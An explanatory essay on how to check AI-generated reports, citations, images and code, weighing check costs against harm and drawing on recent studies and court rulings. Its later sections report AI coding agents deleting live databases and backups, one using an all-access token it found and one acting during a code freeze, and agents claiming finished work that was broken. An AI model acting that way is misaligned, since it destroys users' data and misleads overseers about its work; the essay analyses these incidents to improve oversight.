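*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checkers on claims from long research reports written by AI. Four of the checkers split sentences into small claims and compared them with short extracts from search results. They were right 52.5% to 58.5% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 59% they would have scored by calling every claim supported. They failed mainly at finding evidence, and recognised only 37% to 58% of the claims that had support.

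Another checker, adapted from a general research agent, made the opposite mistake and accepted too many claims. It correctly accepted 99% of the supported claims, but a third of all the claims it accepted lacked adequate support, because it often treated a page on roughly the right topic as sufficient evidence. The researchers' own checker reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about the details. It was right 83.4% of the time with GPT-4.1, at about $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with the newer GPT-5.

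### The arithmetic of eighty claims

A report can be unlikely to be free of errors even if nearly all of its claims are true. Suppose it makes 80 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is:

0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20

So about four out of five such reports contain at least one false claim, and the average report contains 1.6 false claims. For a report to have a 95% chance of containing none, each claim would need a 99.94% chance of being true.

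Checking all 80 claims at six minutes each takes eight hours, nearly fifty times as long as reading the report. Six minutes is probably too short for difficult subjects. Huang and colleagues found that a report can contain hundreds of claims and that one hard claim can take hours to check.

Errors often come in groups. If the model misread one sales table, every figure it took from that table may be wrong. At the same average accuracy, more reports would be free of errors than if errors occurred independently, but the reports with errors would have more of them on average.

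### How accurately specialists judge claims

Huang and colleagues tested how well people can do this work by recruiting PhD students in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. Each student wrote research questions on topics they had published on. AI systems then wrote reports on those questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students judged claims that the researchers had selected as important or likely to be wrong. Among these, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers. They created 120 of the 143 by altering sentences from the reports to make them wrong, for instance by reversing cause and effect or removing a qualification.

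Without AI verdicts, the specialists were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims, even though their full pay depended on passing this test. Most of the hidden claims were deliberately wrong, so calling them all unsupported would have scored 84%. The result mainly shows that specialists miss many plausible errors in their own fields. It doesn't show how often they would be right about ordinary claims.

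They did much better when they could review an AI checker's work. In three further rounds, they saw the verdicts and reasons of increasingly good checkers and decided whether to change their own answers. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at difficult claims more than once.

The first AI checker was right on about 73% of the hidden claims. The specialists who had reviewed its verdicts were right more often, so they weren't just copying it. When a specialist had been right and the checker was wrong, the specialist switched to the wrong answer only about one time in six. But when both had made the same mistake, which happened on 11% of the hidden claims, the mistake always remained. Agreement between a person and a model therefore didn't guarantee that either was right.

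Reviewing disagreements also took the specialists much less time than judging every claim from scratch. The first round, without AI verdicts, took about two-thirds of their total time, and the three later rounds together took the rest.

### Links, sources and support

A report with citations saves the checker from having to search for sources, but a citation may not support the sentence it is attached to. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested citations in research reports by 14 models. A program extracted each link and the sentences it was meant to support, then tried to open the page. A learned judge decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are the results for six of the models:

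| Model | Links that work | Relevant sources | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Testing whether links worked was the easiest check to automate and the least informative. Almost every link from GPT-5.4 worked, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claims attached to them. A reader who clicks on a few links and sees pages on the right subject could easily overestimate the report's accuracy.

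Letting the models search more made their citations less accurate. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searching the web or opening a page, 78.6% of its citations supported their claims. This fell to 45.9% with a limit of ten calls and 16.7% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate fell from 80.0% with a limit of two to 57.9% with a limit of 150. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. Deeper searches may also lead models to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

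These rates don't show how many of the claims are false. The judge rejected a citation if the page didn't mention the fact, even if the fact was true. The program also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every earlier uncited sentence in it, which may have caused some of the failures. The judge can make mistakes too, although the researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions when setting it up.

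A claim supported by its source can also be false if the source is wrong or out of date. Huang and colleagues therefore compared claims with the wider scientific literature, whereas Onweller and colleagues looked only at the cited pages.

### When every claim has support

A report can mislead its readers even if every claim has a source that supports it. Suppose two studies found that electric bicycles sold well in flat cities, and a third found that they sold badly in a hilly one. A report could cite only the first two and conclude that electric bicycles sell well. The citations would support this, but a bicycle shop owner in a hilly city would get bad advice.

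*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim *smoothed* if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

To measure smoothing, they had one AI agent search all of a report's cited documents for evidence supporting a claim, and another search them for evidence limiting or contradicting it. A model trained as a judge then compared the claim with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, with 3 or more treated as a material problem. On one set of research questions, the share of main conclusions scoring at least 3 was 27% in reports by GPT-5.6 Sol, 52% in those by Claude Opus 5.5, and 93% in those by Gemini Deep Research.

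One report concluded that three techniques together would keep very large AI models fast. Its sources showed that each technique could help in some settings, but not that the three worked well together. Another report stated that a method "fundamentally resolves" a problem, although the evidence showed that the method only reduces it.

These agents often hadn't read their sources. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts in the search results, which for Luna were typically about 585 characters long. Such extracts can miss a study's limitations, which are often further down the page.

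The researchers then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of claims scoring at least 3 fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Making only one of these changes had a much smaller effect. The new reports often reached the same conclusions but included the limits that the earlier ones had left out.

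The judge may overstate the problem. One of two human reviewers scored a sample of the claims and found material smoothing in only 62% of those the judge had flagged for it. Even a careful count of smoothed claims would miss some misleading reports. A report that lists eight real advantages of electric bicycles but leaves out the fire risk can mislead without exaggerating any claim.

### Advice, argument and fiction

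Some sentences contain no fact to look up. Huang and colleagues gave these a separate label, which covers opinions, vague speculation, moral judgements and rhetoric. The owner originally asked for advice on whether the shop should sell electric bicycles. A checker can confirm the prices and sales figures behind the answer, but the right decision also depends on how much money the owner can afford to lose. Someone who knows the business can judge whether the advice suits it. Waiting to see how the bicycles sell would be a slow and not very reliable test, since good advice can turn out badly.

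A reader can find some faults in an argument without looking anything up. Suppose a generated report includes the argument that electric bicycles cost more than ordinary ones, so selling them will increase a shop's profits. Electric bicycles may cost more, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because profit also depends on what the shop pays for them and how many it sells. It is harder to notice that the best objection is missing, because the reader has to know of it or think of it.

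In fiction, a false statement isn't necessarily a fault. If a bicycle shop wants a children's story for its newsletter, the story can include a talking bicycle. A program can check the story's length and look for words that are too difficult. A careful reader would notice if the bicycle changed from red to blue for no reason. To find out whether the story is funny, the shop could read it to some children.

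A rubric can make readers' judgements easier to compare by listing the qualities to look for and describing what each score means. For the story, it might cover whether the ending follows from what came before and whether a six-year-old could follow the plot. Readers using the same rubric can still disagree about the same text. Singha Roy and colleagues had two people score 73 claims for smoothing, and the two gave the same score to only 58% of the claims, although 96% of their scores were within one point. Readers scoring a story for charm may well agree less, because they have only their own reactions to go on, whereas those two people had evidence to compare each claim with.

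Like a test suite, a rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. A story could score well on plot, vocabulary and length and still bore the children it was written for.

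## Deciding how much checking an output needs

Trusting an output means relying on it without further checking. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A bicycle shop loses little if the story in its newsletter is dull, so one read is probably enough, but a faulty payment program could cost the shop thousands of dollars.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) also treats accepting an AI's output as a decision about when to rely on it. It cites automation research that aims for people to rely on a system only as far as it is reliable. It also cites a finding that people rely on AI more when checking it takes more effort, although being hard to check doesn't make an output's errors any less likely or harmful.

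### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average:

*c* < *q* × *d* × *H*

- *c* is the cost of the check, including any time lost to false alarms.
- *q* is the chance that the output is wrong. If it has already passed some tests, this is the chance that it is wrong despite passing.
- *d* is the chance that the check finds the fault, if there is one.
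- *H* is the harm that finding the fault in time would avoid.

Suppose 10% of outputs of a given kind are wrong, and an hour's check, costing $60, catches half of the wrong ones. The check then catches an error in 5% of outputs, so it is worth doing if an uncaught error would cost more than $1,200 on average.

The average harm that remains after checking is *q* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. If *H* is $10,000 in this example, relying on the output unchecked costs $1,000 on average. The check prevents $500 of that, and the user can apply the rule again to the remaining $500 to decide whether a second check is worthwhile.

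The engineer Addy Osmani thinks that how much review a change needs depends almost entirely on its "blast radius", the damage it could do (*Agentic Code Review*). Blast radius is roughly *H*, but the other quantities can matter just as much. A check that has almost no chance of finding the fault is a waste of money, however much damage the fault could do.

All four numbers are usually guesses. Someone who can't tell whether an error would cost $10,000 or $50,000 can try both figures in the formula, and will often get the same answer. The formula is also based only on averages, so a shop that couldn't survive losing $50,000 should spend more on avoiding that loss than the formula indicates.

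### Five examples

The numbers in this table are invented, and assume that a person's time costs $60 an hour.

| Output | Check | *c* | *q* | *d* | *H* | Harm prevented | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-renaming script, with a backup | Read the code for 15 minutes | $15 | 10% | 80% | $20 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Payment routine | Test and review it for two days | $960 | 5% | 70% | $50,000 | $1,750 | $750 |
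| Decorative picture | Look at it for ten seconds | $0.17 | 20% | 80% | $10 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Picture offered as evidence | Compare it with other evidence for four hours | $240 | 50% | 60% | $20,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Report for a decision | Check five key claims for half an hour each | $150 | 30% | 60% | $15,000 | $2,700 | $1,800 |

Reading the script, which takes 15 minutes, is the only check here that isn't worth the time. If the script gives 2,000 photographs the wrong names, the owner can restore them from the backup in about 20 minutes, so running it and looking at the result makes more sense. Without a backup, a mistake might cost $5,000, and reading the script first would prevent $400 of harm on average.

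The payment routine has the lowest chance of being wrong but needs the most expensive check. Another day of review would cost $480, so it would have to find nearly two-thirds of the remaining faults to pay for itself.

The picture offered as evidence is a blurred security-camera image of a thief, which the shop's owner has sharpened with an image model. The model has to fill in details that the camera didn't record, so the sharp face may belong to nobody, or to an innocent customer. Looking closely won't help, because an invented face can look as real as a recorded one. The owner has to go back to the original footage and talk to witnesses. This check prevents more harm than any other in the table, but it also leaves the most harm unprevented, so the owner might do better not to use the picture at all.

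For the report on electric bicycles, the owner checks only the five claims that the decision depends on. Checking another 75 claims at six minutes each would cost $450. If that raised *d* from 60% to 65%, it would prevent only an additional $225 of harm.

### When code has the advantage

Relying on these outputs without checking them would cost an average of $2 for the script, $2 for the decorative picture, $2,500 for the payment routine, $4,500 for the report and $10,000 for the sharpened picture. The average cost varies widely within both code and pictures because *H* varies far more across these outputs than the error rate does.

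Code can need less checking than prose when either could do the job. Suppose the shop wants its sales figures every Monday. If an AI model writes a new summary each week and someone spends half an hour checking it, the checks cost $1,560 a year. If an agent instead writes a program that calculates the figures, four hours of checking costs $240, and the shop needs to repeat it only when the program or the format of the data changes. However, any fault the check missed will recur every week.

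Being able to run code makes the biggest difference to trustworthiness when someone has already written a thorough test suite, as with HTML parsing. The advantage over image and text generators shrinks when the likely faults are ones that tests seldom cover, such as security holes, and disappears when the program could do much more damage than the picture or text. For example, a shop could reasonably put an AI-made picture on a poster after a ten-second look but refuse to use an AI-written payment routine that has passed hundreds of tests.

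### Code acts when it runs

The argument for trusting code is that running it can reveal errors, but running it can also cause harm before anyone sees the result, for example by deleting the wrong files. False text and misleading images do harm mainly through the people who see them, and those people have a chance to doubt what they see.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how this happened to him on 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent worked with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes servers, databases and networks, and keeps a *state file* listing the ones it manages. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev had added the site to the set-up that already ran his online course platform, against Claude's advice to keep the two separate.

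The deletion followed from a series of small mistakes:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed yet and began creating everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
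4. The agent then announced that it would use the command "terraform destroy", because removing the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

The command finished without an error, but it had deleted both the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours later.

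A few minutes spent reading the list of what Terraform was about to delete would have caught the mistake, because the list included the live database. More software tests would not have helped, since the command did exactly what it was designed to do. Terraform normally shows this list and waits for approval, but according to Grigorev's timeline the command ran with automatic approval. He did read the agent's explanation, which was plausible but left out the state file.

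Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. Claude Code can also ask for permission before certain actions, but some programmers prefer to let it act alone, partly to save time (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*).

### Test environments, backups and staged release

People can also make mistakes less harmful, which reduces *H* even if no one finds the fault. For example, they can let the agent work in a test environment, a separate copy of the system where it can delete everything without affecting customers.

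A test environment protects live data only if the agent working in it can't reach that data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, and caused a 30-hour outage. The database was on Railway, a hosting service. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to the whole account. A token limited to a test environment couldn't have deleted the live data.

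Telling an agent not to do something is weaker protection than withholding the access it would need to do it. Fortune (2025) describes an agent from the coding platform Replit that reportedly deleted a company's live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change.

A delay can make a deletion reversible. People who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but Railway deleted the data immediately when a program sent the request directly. Railway recovered PocketOS's database and has since applied the 48-hour delay to direct requests too.

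Backups help only if the same mistake can't destroy them and someone has checked that they work. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automated process builds a new database from the latest backup and counts the rows in one table. This shows that he can restore the backup, though not that every record in it is correct.

In a *staged release*, a new version of a program handles a small share of the work before it handles the rest. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 orders a day, and its new payment routine overcharges one customer in 200. If the routine handles only 1% of orders, it will overcharge an average of 1.5 customers in three days, compared with 150 in a full release. There is a 78% chance that it will overcharge at least one customer in that time, but the shop still needs someone to notice the wrong charge.

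If a staged release cut *H* for the payment routine from $50,000 to $5,000, the two-day review would prevent only $175 of harm on average and would no longer be worth its $960 cost. But a staged release reduces harm only from faults that show up quickly and whose damage the shop can undo. The shop can easily refund an overcharged customer, but it can't get back card numbers that the routine leaks, and an attacker may not use them until after the full release.

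### How people check AI output

Many programmers check the code an agent writes more carefully than the actions it takes. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. But 61% of these reviewers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords. The share was 67% among the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

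Only 38% of respondents relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code, and 20% kept or examined a log of its actions. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

In the survey, the amount of freedom developers gave agents depended much more on the developer than on the type of work, although under the checking rule agents would get the most freedom on tasks where mistakes do little harm. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities such as testing, planning and security for about 2%. Developers of systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others to approve most types of action without close review. People who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were also more likely to do this, perhaps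 because they had used agents more, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much they had used them.

These habits are self-reported, and the respondents don't represent all developers. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. It can also be reasonable to approve a familiar, harmless action without close review.

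Scientists' checks are often less formal. O'Brien and colleagues analysed accounts, collected in mid-2025, from 527 researchers who each described one occasion when they had used AI for programming. Nearly 53% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. The true share who ran the code is probably higher, because the study counted only what people explicitly wrote. Someone who described looking at a chart, for example, didn't count as having run the program that drew it. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to which checks they described.

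A larger Sonar survey of more than 1,100 developers found that 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always verified it before adding it to a project. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it has an interest in showing that people check too little.

Some programmers match their checking to the stakes. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), several said they were stricter with code that customers would use and more lenient with experiments and internal tools. The study describes this as inconsistent, but the practice follows the checking rule, as long as someone checks the experimental code again before customers depend on it.

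### Evidence to ask of an agent

An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence that the work is complete. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have completed work that had missing or broken parts. Willison considers it the developer's job to prove that code works, and Osmani argues that a proposed change should come with evidence that it works, because otherwise someone else has to check it later.

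A user can ask the agent for:

- the commands it ran and their actual output, including failures
- confirmation that it ran the tests after its last change to the code
- any tests that it skipped or couldn't run, and the reason
- how it interpreted unclear parts of the request
- anything it changed outside the code, such as files it deleted or software it installed, and how to undo it

For the delivery function, a useful report might be: "After the final edit, I tried to run 14 tests. Twelve passed, and two did not run because I had no access to the payment system. I assumed that an order of exactly $100 ships free. I did not open the checkout page in a browser." Unlike "All done, everything works," this report lets the owner confirm the assumption immediately and see that the payment system and the checkout page still need checking.

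A software record of the results is better than the agent's description of them. Willison built a tool called Showboat for this. The agent gives Showboat a command, and Showboat runs it and writes both the command and its output into a document. This is meant to stop the agent from writing down the intended result instead of the actual one. The user still has to consider what those commands would have shown if the program were wrong.

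Users need different evidence to check text and images. For a report, the user can ask for the passage that supports each important claim, and ask which sources the agent opened and which appeared only in its search results. For a picture of a product, the user can ask for the photographs the model worked from.

### Who answers for errors

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich addressed this question in a ruling on the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results (LG München I, 2026). Two German publishing companies had complained that these summaries accused them of fraudulent practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. The summaries had confused them with other companies.

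Search engines in Germany normally have limited liability for the pages they link to. The court held that this protection didn't cover Google's AI summaries, because they were Google's own statements. The AI had worded and arranged the summaries itself, and they included claims that weren't on any of the linked pages. The court also found that Google could have checked the summaries against those pages.

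Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court replied that a publisher remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Each user would have to repeat the effort of checking the same summary (*c* in the checking rule), and would lose much of the time it was supposed to save.

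The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google has said it will appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). It concerns false public statements about other companies, so it doesn't settle who pays when an agent deletes its own user's data. Grigorev blamed himself for the loss of his database.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Willison quotes, argue more broadly that whoever deploys an AI agent should answer for what it does, as an employer would for a human writer. Otherwise, they warn, companies could avoid liability by replacing people with AI. Some organisations have already had to answer for AI errors in work they published. Willison also notes that the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a A$440,000 report to the Australian government, which it had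 written with help from AI and which contained errors. When *The New York Times* printed an AI-written summary of a politician's views as a quotation, the newspaper said in its correction that the reporter should have checked it.

Liability can also change how much checking is worthwhile for the company that supplies the output. When a summary falsely calls a publisher a fraud, most of the harm falls on the publisher. If Google counted only its own losses, *H* would be small and few checks would seem worth doing. The court's order allows a fine of up to €250,000 each time Google repeats the banned claims, which gives it a much stronger reason to check.
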